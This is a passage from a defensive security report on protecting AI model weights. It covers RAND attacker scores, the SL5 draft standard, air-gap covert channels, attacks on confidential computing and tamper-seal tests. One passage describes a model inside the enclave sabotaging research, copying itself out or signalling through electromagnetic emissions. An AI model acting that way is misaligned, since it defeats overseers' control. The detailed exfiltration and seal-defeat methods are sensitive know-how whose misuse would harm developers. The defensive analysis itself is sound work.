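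A destination that accepts drives also faces what RAND calls malicious placement of portable devices, an attack outside these six rows. RAND scores it 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, so even an amateur has a 20–40% chance of success. These scores also refer to an average company, where staff may plug a stray device into an ordinary office computer. A site that opens every drive on a separate inspection machine should be harder to attack.

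### Why the scores cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the scores to get the odds of a multi-step attack can give too low a figure, because one step can make another easier. Suppose an OC4 agency needs both access to an air-gapped network, at 20–40%, and a bribed employee, at 60–80%. Multiplying gives 12–32%. But if the bribed employee plugs in the infected drive, getting access becomes much easier, and the true figure could be close to the chance of the bribe alone.

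RAND's definitions also rule out the multiplication. The estimate for each attack already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out other attacks it depends on, so multiplying can count the same obstacle twice. An attack also counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if further steps remain, so a wiretap score of 4 does not mean a 60–80% chance of reading the weights in transit.

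Combining the scores for alternative attacks fails for similar reasons. If an OC4 agency had a 60–80% chance of stealing the weights by wiretap and the same chance by bribery, and the two were independent, its chance of succeeding by at least one route would be 84–96%. But neither score is the chance of a complete theft, and a company that catches one attempt will probably be more alert to the next.

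The scores within a column may describe different actors, because OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, and RAND scored whichever actor in the class was best at each method. Combining a syndicate's chance of bribing someone with an insider's chance of reaching a machine may therefore describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns usually chain several methods, in sequence or in parallel, which a table of separate methods doesn't show.

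A low score can also be falsely reassuring, because it covers only a single operation. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1, but ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4-type operations per year across all their targets.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. They disagreed far more about access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. All six rows in the table come from categories where opinions varied widely, and some of the sharpest disagreements were about side channels. The experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. A one-point difference between two rows at OC4 therefore means little, but the two-point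 difference between wiretaps and air-gapped networks is more likely to be real.

The experts did agree that insiders pose a significant risk that deserves significant effort to address. RAND also suggests that the scores may be too low, because capable states probably have methods that outside experts do not know about. These states also reuse existing tools and infrastructure, so each additional operation takes few extra resources. They could presumably reuse surveillance teams in the same way to follow a courier.

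Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights without being noticed. RAND warns that protection is much harder where the local intelligence services use state power. A hand-carried drive is exposed to this risk because an official can seize it openly at an airport.

Evaluation results and incident reports need a separate estimate, because a person can remember their main findings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 with twenty experts on the theft of research ideas, which leak in much the same way. The participants rated human threats as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5, whereas bribery scored only 1 for the two weakest classes in the 2024 table. Part of the difference is that people can reveal ideas in casual conversation without being bribed. The scales also differ, because the later study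 converted totals of yes-or-no judgements to a five-point scale. A high score there reflects wide agreement that an attack is feasible, and is weaker evidence of how often it would succeed.

### The SL5 draft

RAND used its scores to build the five security levels. It first assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 for the attack it defends against, then adjusted these assignments with the experts. By the initial rule, defences against bribery, wiretaps, theft of devices elsewhere and attacks across an air gap begin at SL3, and defences against side channels and planted employees begin at SL4.

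The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level, SL5, into something developers can build. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of its standard with advice from security staff at AI companies, former government officials and data centre operators. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It supplements the ordinary security controls in NIST's catalogue. Like RAND's scores, it rests on expert judgement, and the people thanked in it do not necessarily endorse all of it.

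Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen inside the draft's weight enclaves, along with research that requires access to the model's internals. Staff cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, because every program must pass testing and be signed before it runs. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network. A full copy of the weights exceeds the outbound limit, so in practice it has to travel on a drive.

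To keep the limit tight, the draft suggests reducing how much data needs to leave the enclave. Systems that consume a lot of data can move inside it. The operator can send only a model's answer, without the intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model could also send out a short experiment plan for weaker models to carry out elsewhere on the isolated network.

Evaluation results are small enough to fit within the limit, but they can only reach the wider isolated network. That network has no external connections, so a report for a regulator would still have to leave on paper or on a hand-carried storage medium.

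Each encrypted link between sites on the wider network needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, each validated under the US government standard FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 or above. If each device had a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both fail would be 0.01%. If there were also a 0.1% chance of a flaw common to both, perhaps in a component they share, the total risk would be about 0.11%, almost all of it from the common flaw. Connecting the devices in series also makes the link less reliable. If each device is out of service 1% of the time and a failure blocks traffic, the link is down about 2% of the time. The draft does not specify how to design backups for such devices.

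Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the hardened area need physical protection, such as reinforced conduit with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted. US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence require such protection only for unencrypted traffic. An organisation can install alarmed conduit between neighbouring buildings but could hardly do so between cities.

### People inside the building and on the road

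The draft counters bribery with two-person integrity. At least two authorised people must be present at all times in a Red Zone, the draft's name for a hardened area where staff may store or process protected information. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, including one custodian from that tier. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone, as when a sender splits a key among couriers.

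An attacker must then corrupt two people, or corrupt one and deceive the other. Planted employees are harder to stop, because the employer has to discover a false background. Under the draft, companies would collect a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, interview references for the higher tiers, and screen the highest tier again every 13 months. But a private company cannot search everything a government can, and the draft is least certain about the people a hand-carried channel most depends on. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting can ever be sufficient for SL5, and they are unsure how to assess foreign staff and how much monitoring California and Illinois would allow.

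It also covers journeys in much less detail than buildings. The two-person rule applies to Red Zones, and a drive travelling between two facilities is outside them. For the trip, the draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards". One explanation is that courier procedures can wait for a later version because they take weeks to write, while a shielded building takes years. Until then, an organisation has to decide for itself whether two people travel with the drive and who guards it overnight.

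In a Red Zone, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is lying in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. A thief who copies one gigabyte per second would get 300 GB in five minutes and 900 GB in 15, less than half of a 2 TB file. If a drive were left in a hotel room for an evening, the thief would have time to copy the whole file and put the drive back.

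Carrying a drive avoids side channels in transit because an unpowered drive processes nothing that could leak through emissions. The risk is at the two ends of the trip. The draft calls for shielded racks around enclave computers that handle the weights, with 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which reduces the power of an escaping radio signal to one ten-billionth. Whether every site needs such strong shielding is another open question.

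### Can a long-distance link ever be safe enough?

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions, one of which is how secure long-distance links are against a leading state. They invite evidence that would change the requirements.

Until someone settles the matter, the ban on direct links between enclaves and the outbound limit provide a second defence. An attacker who breaks the encryption on a low-capacity link still cannot extract the weights through it in a useful time. A link fast enough for joint training lacks this protection because the sites would exchange files comparable in size to the weights, so broken encryption or a compromised computer at either end could expose the whole model.

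The same doubt should apply to the links the draft permits. The wider network holds research code and methods, which the draft also counts as critical assets. These are too small for a bandwidth limit to protect. If two encryption devices are not enough to stop an OC5 attacker, developers will have to reconsider the links between offices as well as those between enclaves.

If the answer is no, a developer training a model has few options. It can put all the necessary chips in one facility, which then needs all the power and cooling, or it can train at several sites and carry updates between them. The draft's speculative daily courier exchange is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. Reinforcement learning suits couriers better than most training because each site's copy of the model can attempt tasks for hours before there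 is anything to send. Training methods that combine results every few seconds could not use couriers.

The standard is intended mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research. The slowdown would be a serious problem for them, because being months behind a competitor could matter more there than anywhere else. Such a laboratory might accept a less secure link to avoid the delay, or train at a single site and use couriers only for finished models. The draft acknowledges that training across several sites may prove infeasible under its rules.

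### A data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since proposed a narrower solution, in which SL5 facilities only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes. It also relies on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a component or protocol meets its specification.

A facility that answers questions needs one path to bring questions in and another to send answers out. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions make a loop, and an attacker who submits questions and reads the answers could in principle communicate with malicious software inside. The diodes are useful if they prevent the part of the system exposed to outside questions from extracting the weights. Strict division of the system and proven protocols are meant to ensure this. However, a proof covers only what the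 designers wrote into the specification, and the outgoing path still needs a limit on quantity or content to keep the weights from leaving through it.

RAND says that organisations can build such data centres today with proven technology. The SL5 draft seems less optimistic, as it finds gaps in the security features of current AI chips and allows vendors years to close them. The two probably differ because a research laboratory constantly changes its code and needs access to its models' internals, whereas RAND's facility runs fixed software with limited connections and few visitors. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It calls for detailed designs and prototypes as the next step.

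Loading a new model is a separate problem from answering questions. An inward data diode or a carried drive could deliver the weights. With fixed software, deliveries would presumably be rare, so delivery speed would matter less than the checks on incoming weights. For example, whoever loads the model could run the signature check on a separate machine and require a second person to approve the result.

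The SL5 draft requires more than a signature check for incoming data. All external data must wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, while software screens it for attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training examples. Human reviewers examine what the software flags, or a sample of it. The rule applies to hand-carried drives as well as downloads, and even a courier with a good record can deliver a malicious file. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

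### General rules for carried media

Organisations that have to move weights now cannot wait for the SL5 standard, and guidance specific to AI data centres is still new. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that facilities for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value, and that their defenders must plan for attacks by states and sophisticated insiders. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), draws on experience with supercomputers to analyse threats and gaps, and gives basic recommendations. Most of the guidance for the transfer itself still comes from older, general rules.

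NIST's control for media transport, MP-5, lets each organisation choose which media the rule covers and which safeguards it uses, so a locked pouch and an armed escort can both comply. An auditor who hears that a developer "follows MP-5" should therefore ask which media and safeguards the developer chose.

A second NIST control, SC-37, covers out-of-band channels. The organisation specifies which items it will send by a separate route, what that route is, and which people or systems should receive them. Typical items are passwords, encryption keys, backups and security updates. NIST gives the example of an encrypted file whose key travels by a different channel. An optional addition to the control is to take measures to ensure that only the intended recipient gets the item, such as using a courier service that checks official photo identification before handing it over.

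NIST includes ordinary post among its examples of an out-of-band channel, so a channel described this way is separate from the usual one but not necessarily secure. SC-37 is based on the idea that a break-in on the usual channel leaves the other one unharmed, which is true only if the two are independent. If the sender arranges a courier's flights by email, an intruder reading the email knows when the drive will be at the airport. A phone call to confirm a hash is no better if it runs over an office network that the intruder controls.

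The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a "rule of two" for protecting classified data with commercial products, which is the model for the paired encryption devices in the SL5 draft. The NSA's data-at-rest package applies the rule to stored data by using two independent layers of encryption. A thief who steals a carried drive and finds a flaw in one product still has to get through the other. The second layer adds little if both keys are carried in the same envelope, and neither layer protects a drive that is already unlocked.

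The three sets of rules complement each other reasonably well for weights. MP-5 covers the drive, SC-37 covers the keys, and the NSA's approach reduces reliance on any single encryption product. The rules do little to ensure that audit information is complete.

### How stronger AI changes the 2024 scores

RAND scored what was feasible in 2024 and warned that some scores could change substantially. It marked the methods it expected to change fastest, including tricking employees, cracking passwords and several attacks specific to AI systems. None of the six rows in the table is marked. That still seems right for bribery but is less certain for air-gapped networks.

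In the incident Croxton describes, OpenAI agents did sustained, coordinated intrusion work, which RAND's classes measure in people and months. The agents escaped from software containers, so the incident is not evidence that AI can cross an air gap.

The classes combine technical skill with other resources. A crime syndicate with enough capable agents might match the technical labour of OC4 without gaining OC4's legal cover, access to telephone networks or experience in recruiting informants. RAND's single scale would fit such a group badly. A rough correction is to move the group one column to the right for methods that depend mainly on software and leave its other scores unchanged.

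The correction raises the syndicate's score for a large ready supply of unknown software flaws from 2 to 4. Its score for digital access to air-gapped networks stays at 2, because the experts gave OC3 and OC4 the same score. On these figures, stronger AI makes a connected system much more dangerous to run and an isolated one only slightly more dangerous, which strengthens the case for cutting the connection. This does not favour a courier over an inward diode, since either allows the connection to be cut. The correction is crude, however, because a score of 2 covers everything from 20% to 40% and the experts had human attackers in mind.

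An AI attacker could also weaken one advantage of isolation, that malicious software on a drive has to work without instructions. A capable AI agent could adapt as it went, if it fitted on the drive or could use computing power inside the enclave. The attacker might also be the model in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and note that an advanced model might signal through a computer's electromagnetic emissions. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it. The air-gap row should probably score higher than it did in 2024, though nobody has repeated RAND's exercise for weights with current AI in mind.

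The rows about people and physical access should change more slowly, because an attacker still has to meet the courier or get hold of the drive. AI can help the attacker prepare, for example by searching records for employees in debt or by imitating a manager's voice on the phone. A courier who accepts changes of route or recipient by phone can be fooled this way. The sender can reduce the risk by fixing both in writing before departure and telling the courier to return to base if anything seems to have changed.

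## Laboratory attacks on isolated computers

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about attacks on isolated networks and about leaked emissions. Laboratory experiments can settle part of that disagreement. Researchers have repeatedly used radio, sound, light or heat to send data covertly out of computers with no network connection. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel did much of this work. Other researchers have attacked processors that are supposed to hide data from whoever holds the machine, which matters when a developer delivers weights to somebody else's building.

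### Radio, sound, light and heat

In a covert-channel experiment, a program on the isolated computer switches a component between two states, one for 1 and the other for 0. A nearby receiver detects the changes and turns them back into data.

In the newest experiment, *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) used USB ports to change the state of attached devices, encoding data in a phone's charging status or the light on a mouse. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned a monitor cable into a transmitter for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system used by environmental sensors and pet trackers. A suitable receiver may already be near the target, and some are open to anyone. Guri sent ultrasound from computer speakers to a smartwatch in *SmartAttack* (2025) and used radio emissions from a computer's memory in *RAMBO* (2024).

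Two older channels use mains wiring and heat. PowerHammer (2019) sends data through the wiring by varying the current a computer draws, and BitWhisper (2015) warms one computer so that the temperature sensor in a neighbouring computer responds. Choi and colleagues list data rates for both channels but not error rates.

| Experiment | Set-up | Distance | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
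| Choi and colleagues, USB power | Windows laptop and Ubuntu desktop | Phone plugged in, mouse in view, or antenna touching the cable | 0.2–0.25 by phone, 1 by mouse | No overall rate; two radio messages of 6 and 48 bits arrived intact |
| Sun and colleagues, video cable | Computer with monitor, commercial LoRa receivers | 40 m in an office, 87.5 m outdoors, 132 m with a software-defined radio | Up to 21,600 | Range measured to the last point where a 24-bit message arrived intact |
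| Guri, ultrasound | Laptop or separate speakers, smartwatch | 1–9 m | 5–50 | From a laptop, none at 5 bits per second; at 50, up to 12.5% as far as 7 m |
| Guri, memory | Three desktop computers, software-defined radio | 3 m at the fast rate, 7 m at the slow one | 1,000 or 100 | 2–4% at 3 m (fast), none at 7 m (slow) |
| PowerHammer, mains current | Sensor on the power line | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | – |
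| BitWhisper, heat | Two computers side by side | Adjacent | 1–8 per hour | – |

The longest range and the highest data rate usually come from different settings. At the setting that reached 87.5 metres, a 24-bit message took at least eight frames on a 60-frame-per-second screen, so the rate was at most 180 bits per second. In the memory experiment, slowing the signal from 1,000 to 100 bits per second extended the error-free range from two metres to seven.

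Some of the error rates rest on very little data. In the smartwatch experiment, every error rate between zero and total failure is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each figure came from a single message of about 24 bits. At 50 bits per second, the laptop's signal failed completely at eight metres but arrived without errors at nine. The experiment shows that the channel can work but gives a poor estimate of how often it does.

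The USB channel also works only with some equipment. On the Windows laptop, it worked with a mouse, a webcam and a hub, but not with a keyboard or a headset. None of the five worked on the Ubuntu desktop. Both phones worked with both computers.

Sun and colleagues list an older result, BitJabber, that matters more for weights than anything in the table. It is a radio channel from computer memory that reached 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second within three metres. The earlier estimate of 50 years to leak 2 TB of weights after tenfold compression assumed 1,000 bits per second. At BitJabber's top rate, the same leak would take about two months. The receiver would have to stay within three metres throughout, which guards ought to notice. Still, the claim that covert channels are too slow to leak weights depends partly on keeping unauthorised equipment out of the room.

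### What the attacker needs first

All of these experiments start with the researchers' own program already running on the isolated computer. In a real attack, someone would first have to get the program there. Infected drives have carried malicious software onto isolated networks before. Choi and colleagues also gave their program administrator rights and left open how an attacker would obtain them.

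The attacker then needs a receiver in the right place. For the smartwatch attack, the attacker must also infect a watch whose owner works near the computer. Reception depends on which way the wearer faces, because the body absorbs ultrasound. The USB attack requires a phone running the attacker's app, a view of the phone or mouse, or an antenna touching the cable. LoRa makes this step much easier, since the attacker can use a neighbour's receiver.

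A user may also notice the transmission. Switching a mouse off and on interrupts whoever is using it, and Windows may display notifications. The video-cable attack needs control of the screen, although Sun and colleagues could turn the display dark while the cable kept transmitting. Both attacks therefore suit an unattended computer, for example at night. In the USB design, the receiver cannot acknowledge a message or request it again, so the program has to choose what to steal and repeat it without help.

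The demonstrations show that a computer without a network cable can still send data out. They don't measure how likely a theft is, because the researchers infected the computer themselves, knew what to send and put the receiver where it worked. A 96% success rate in the laboratory applies only to the last step of a long operation.

An insider who can plug in a drive will often find it simpler to copy the data and walk out. Covert channels become attractive when the recipient wipes or destroys each drive, so that drives go in but don't come out. To leak the key to the weights this way and use it, an attacker needs both a copied drive and an infected destination computer, which is a task for a serious intelligence service.

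### Shielding, distance, bans and jamming

Shielding has the largest measured effect. In the memory experiment, copper foil weakened the radio signal by more than 100 decibels. The unshielded signal was 38 decibels above the background at half a metre, so foil of that quality would push it well below the background. Guri calls shielded enclosures too costly for wide use. This objection is fair for an office full of computers, but much weaker for a few racks that hold weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

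Sun and colleagues tested video cables from five manufacturers, all wrapped in metal foil, a cheaper form of shielding. Every cable still sent readable messages. The signal was also readable 15 metres away through 30 centimetres of exterior concrete, and ten metres away through two interior walls.

Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through metal enclosures that stop radio waves. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) lists a method that uses magnetic fields to get data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure built to block electromagnetic signals. Choi and colleagues report speeds of up to five bits per second for a similar channel, MAGNETO, which is enough to leak a 256-bit key in under a minute. The SL5 draft's requirement for shielded racks starts at one kilohertz, so it may not cover such a signal. The phone that receives the signal has to be close by,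 so keeping phones at a distance is a useful second defence.

The distance needed depends on the channel. Guri suggests keeping radio receivers several metres from isolated computers. That would defeat the fast version of his memory attack, but the slow version worked at seven metres, the longest distance he tested. An operator would have to control a circle of about 5.5 hectares to keep receivers beyond the 132 metres that Sun and colleagues reached, and few urban sites could do so. Sun and colleagues add that existing standards for air-gapped networks focus on disconnecting the computers and don't yet require clearing commercial wireless devices from the surrounding area.

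Banning phones and watches costs much less and removes the receivers for several channels. None of these experiments measured how well a ban works. Guri warns that people get around such rules and that checking compliance takes staff time. A ban also doesn't remove a LoRa receiver across the street or a camera that sees the light on a mouse.

There is even less evidence for jamming, since none of the four recent experiments tested a jammer. Guri expects radio jammers to disturb legitimate equipment and use a lot of power, and ultrasonic jammers might interfere with medical or industrial sensors. A program that uses the memory at random could mask the memory signal, but it would slow the computer, and malware with enough privileges could stop the program.

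Guri tried software that watches for suspicious memory activity, but it raised many false alarms because hundreds of legitimate processes constantly use memory. Choi and colleagues recommend logging repeated changes to USB devices, which should be rarer than memory use, but they haven't tested a detector. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to tamper with the log.

Removing components an isolated computer doesn't need is probably the best-value defense. A machine without speakers can't run the smartwatch attack as Guri tested it, but other parts can also make noise. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of the field, describes channels that use fans, capacitors and inkjet printers, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) adds sound from a screen. An operator can remove the printer, but a computer can hardly work without capacitors.

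### From desktop computers to a hall of accelerators

The four recent experiments all used ordinary desktops or laptops. Servers in a data centre usually have no monitor, speakers or mouse, so most of the methods that worked in three of the experiments would not work on them. Administrators' workstations do have these devices, so they deserve as much protection as the servers if they ever handle keys or audit information.

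Every server has memory and fans, but a hall of accelerators is loud, and its thousands of memory chips give off radio noise at frequencies similar to the attack's signal. In the memory experiment, Guri ran his program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others, and kept errors below 1%. He cautions that heavy work elsewhere on the same machine could interrupt the signal. AI training is very heavy work, so his desktop figures probably overstate what an attacker could do in a busy data centre.

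Noise is more likely to slow a channel than to close it. An attacker who makes each bit last 100 times as long gains up to 20 decibels against random noise. At 10 bits per second instead of Guri's 1,000, the channel would still leak a 256-bit key in 26 seconds. The gain may be smaller in practice because noise from neighbouring computers isn't random, but an attacker could also wait for a quiet period. A noisy hall is therefore reasonable extra protection for weights, but not reliable protection for keys.

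Accelerators may also be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from the power a chip draws or the radio waves it emits during normal operation, without infecting the computer. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first proof of concept in which a graphics card running a language model leaked information detectable beyond the card's immediate vicinity. The test used a consumer card, the RTX 4090, and recovering a model would require much more than detecting leakage.

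*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) explains part of that distance. It finds that the number of power measurements needed to recover a complete neural network grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights matters little. If each extra layer doubled the number of measurements, a model with 80 layers would need about 6 × 10²³ times as many as a model with one. The doubling is a made-up figure, and the result covers only one family of attacks, but it makes stealing an entire large model this way look unlikely.

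A customised version of a public model can be easier to steal. *Kraken* notes that a common fine-tuning method changes only a small subset of the weights, so a thief who downloads the public original needs only that subset. A government that adapts an open model with secret data might lose those valuable weights this way long before anyone could extract a frontier model.

### Hiding weights from whoever holds the machine

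Confidential computing is meant to keep weights hidden even while the recipient's computer is using them. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory so that neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read it. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement that the expected program is running in this protected mode. A developer can withhold the weights' decryption key until a valid attestation arrives.

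*CloakLM* (2026) reports that ordinary serving systems send model weights unencrypted between the main computer and the graphics processor, and that someone with physical access could intercept them by attaching a device. Confidential computing protects against this but adds some delay.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that the protection is weak against someone who has the hardware. They extracted a signing key from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date by observing the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. They spent under $1,000 on equipment, buying parts second-hand, while earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. The attack needs physical access and control of the operating system's core, which a site's operator normally has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack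 takes three minutes.

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign false attestations. They passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running work on an unprotected graphics processor. The applications they broke included a front end for a language model. They didn't report stealing any weights, but a developer who releases the decryption key whenever a valid attestation arrives could be sending it to an unprotected machine.

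The flaw lies in how server processors encrypt memory. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeats and gradually build a dictionary matching encrypted text to data. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. Large models need the newer design, which can protect a terabyte. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update.

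A second attack, Battering RAM, costs even less. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says its researchers extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers using limited access to the motherboard and a module costing less than 50 euros. According to the abstract of a talk at TU Graz, *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the attack also defeats the firmware fixes for the team's previous one. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

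The manufacturers do not consider their products to promise protection against these attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans to fix TEE.fail, and Intel (2025) kept its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In response to Battering RAM, Intel recommended an integrity mode, available on some newer processors, that adds protection against that attack. It also advised customers to find out who physically controls the machines they trust.

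Some attacks don't require opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An intruder on the network could in principle use such a method, so isolating the machine still helps.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, in confidential mode, encrypts transfers to and from the main processor but not its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2 TB model needs at least 25 of them, and a secure set-up has to route traffic between them through the main computer. The later B100 encrypts both the memory and the links. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. The entry is only one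 line long, so it is weak evidence, and it doesn't give the size of the models.

Confidential computing therefore protects weights reasonably well from an administrator who can't touch the hardware, but poorly from the organisation that owns the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these physical attacks better, because an intruder has to install a device on site, but the developer then has to rely on guards who work for the recipient.

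Some operators of confidential-computing systems have responded by checking where a processor is, or by accepting attestations only from a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. A developer that doesn't fully trust the recipient could also deliver its own server in a sealed case and add its processor to the list. The recipient would have that server for months, and the security of the weights would depend on whether the seal reveals that someone has worked inside the case for three minutes.

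## Tests of seals, found drives and malicious model files

Seals have done badly in tests. At Los Alamos, a team under the physicist Roger Johnston needed less than a minute to defeat the typical seal, which means opening it and then refitting or replacing it so that an inspector doesn't notice. Schneier put the attack on a server's processor at three minutes, so an intruder might need only about four minutes alone with the sealed case.

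### How quickly seals fail

In the mid-1990s, Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 seals they studied. The applications they had in mind included computer storage media. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006) reported the same result for 244 designs. Half of these protected something critical, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards, which check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

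| | 94 seals | 244 seals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat | Mean 4.3 minutes, range 3 seconds to 125 minutes | Mean 1.4 minutes, median 43 seconds |
| Cost of the first attack | Mean $56 | Mean $78, median $5 |
| Cost of repeating it | – | Mean 62 cents, median 5 cents |
| Extra time per extra dollar spent on the seal | Under 1 second | 0.3 seconds |

The 4.3-minute figure averages all 132 attacks the team demonstrated. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) explains that the 1.4-minute figure averages only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop doesn't mean that seals got worse.

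The times are for one person who has practised the attack and uses ordinary tools. Someone who learns which seal a company uses can usually buy the same model and practise at home. The team took an average of 2.3 hours, and a median of 12 minutes, to think of an attack that eventually worked.

Price was a poor guide to quality. Each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal, so a seal that cost $100 more would take 30 seconds longer to defeat. Electronic seals were not much better than mechanical ones, partly because inspectors relied on the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

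These results are weaker evidence of how often tampering would go unnoticed in practice. Johnston and Garcia counted a seal as defeated if the usual inspection for that seal would have missed the evidence, and the usual inspection is often poor. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 60% of their attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures and another 27% have feasible but harder ones. Most of these countermeasures are changes to how people fit and inspect the seal. A company therefore gets far more for its money by improving inspections than by buying a more expensive seal, though about one attack in eight would still have no practical countermeasure.

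### What inspectors notice

At a 2006 conference on seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection specialists to identify which food and drug products a student had tampered with. The student had worked quickly with readily available tools, and the specialists did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is cheaper and flimsier than a security seal, and the specialists had presumably not trained on these particular products, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for couriers' cases. But it suggests that even inspectors with general expertise need to know what damage to look for on the specific seal they are checking.

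The team also tested how secure ancient clay seals had been. They stamped clay with modern brass seals, forged the impressions using materials available thousands of years ago, and asked volunteers to find the forgeries. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many genuine impressions fake. But copying had shrunk the forgeries by 7.5 to 9.5%, which an inspector could see by holding one next to an original. Johnston notes that most modern inspectors still have no original to compare. A sender could fix this by giving the destination a few unused seals of the same type in advance, by a different route from the drive.

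False alarms matter less for weights than for most cargo. If an inspector wrongly rejects a drive, the sender destroys the key and sends another drive the next day. False alarms are a bigger problem at a site that receives drives daily, because staff who keep raising them will probably start ignoring their own doubts.

### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

The most detailed account of seals in everyday use is *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011), which describes what Appel found as an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's paperless voting machines. The state relied on seals to show that nobody had replaced the chips that hold the vote-counting software.

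Poll workers were supposed to remove a seal after the polls closed and write down its serial number. In a sample of 50 results forms from the February 2008 primary, half had no seal number. That November, Appel's observers watched five polling places close and saw workers in two of them leave the seals on the floor. If half the inspectors don't record the number, a substitute seal with the wrong number will go unnoticed at least half the time, however well made the original was.

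Whenever the plaintiffs' experts showed that the seals were easy to defeat, the state proposed different ones. In court, Appel removed and replaced every seal in the third scheme in under 45 minutes, including the seven minutes needed to change the chips even without seals. He was an amateur and had practised little on most of the seals. He also handed the judge two padlock seals, one of which he had tampered with. She said she could see no difference, though her written opinion later called the damage visible but subtle.

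The fourth scheme used six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston, who also testified, had never seen more than three on one item, even in nuclear safeguards. He argued that so many seals make security worse, because inspectors can't give each one enough attention and have to learn the signs of tampering for every type. For the same reason, one seal that the recipient knows well probably protects a courier's case better than four that nobody examines.

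In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure for using seals and to train its inspectors. The state missed the July deadline, and in September it still had not chosen which seals to use. Appel lists eight conditions that any such procedure must meet. For a drive in a locked container, they are roughly the following.

1. The seal is in place whenever an attacker could reach the container, and nobody can get at the drive without removing it.
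2. An attacker can't easily refit the seal or substitute another with the same number.
3. The source records which numbered seal went on which container and protects that record from tampering.
4. Staff at the destination know what damage to look for on this type of seal, inspect it, and compare its number with the record.
5. When they report a problem, somebody acts on it.

Appel thinks the seal probably won't work if any of these conditions is missing. The second is harder to meet than it seems. The number on one county's seal suggested that the manufacturer had started numbering from zero for that order, so another customer could have received seals with the same numbers. A buyer should ask the manufacturer never to repeat a number.

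Appel thinks seals can be effective when they protect a purpose-built container, for a limited time, against people with limited access, in an organisation that rewards staff for reporting problems. A drive on a six-hour trip can meet all of these conditions, but a developer's server in a customer's building meets very few, because it stays there for months and the customer's staff control the room and have a reason not to report anything awkward. The developer should therefore assume that an ordinary seal gives that server little protection from the customer.

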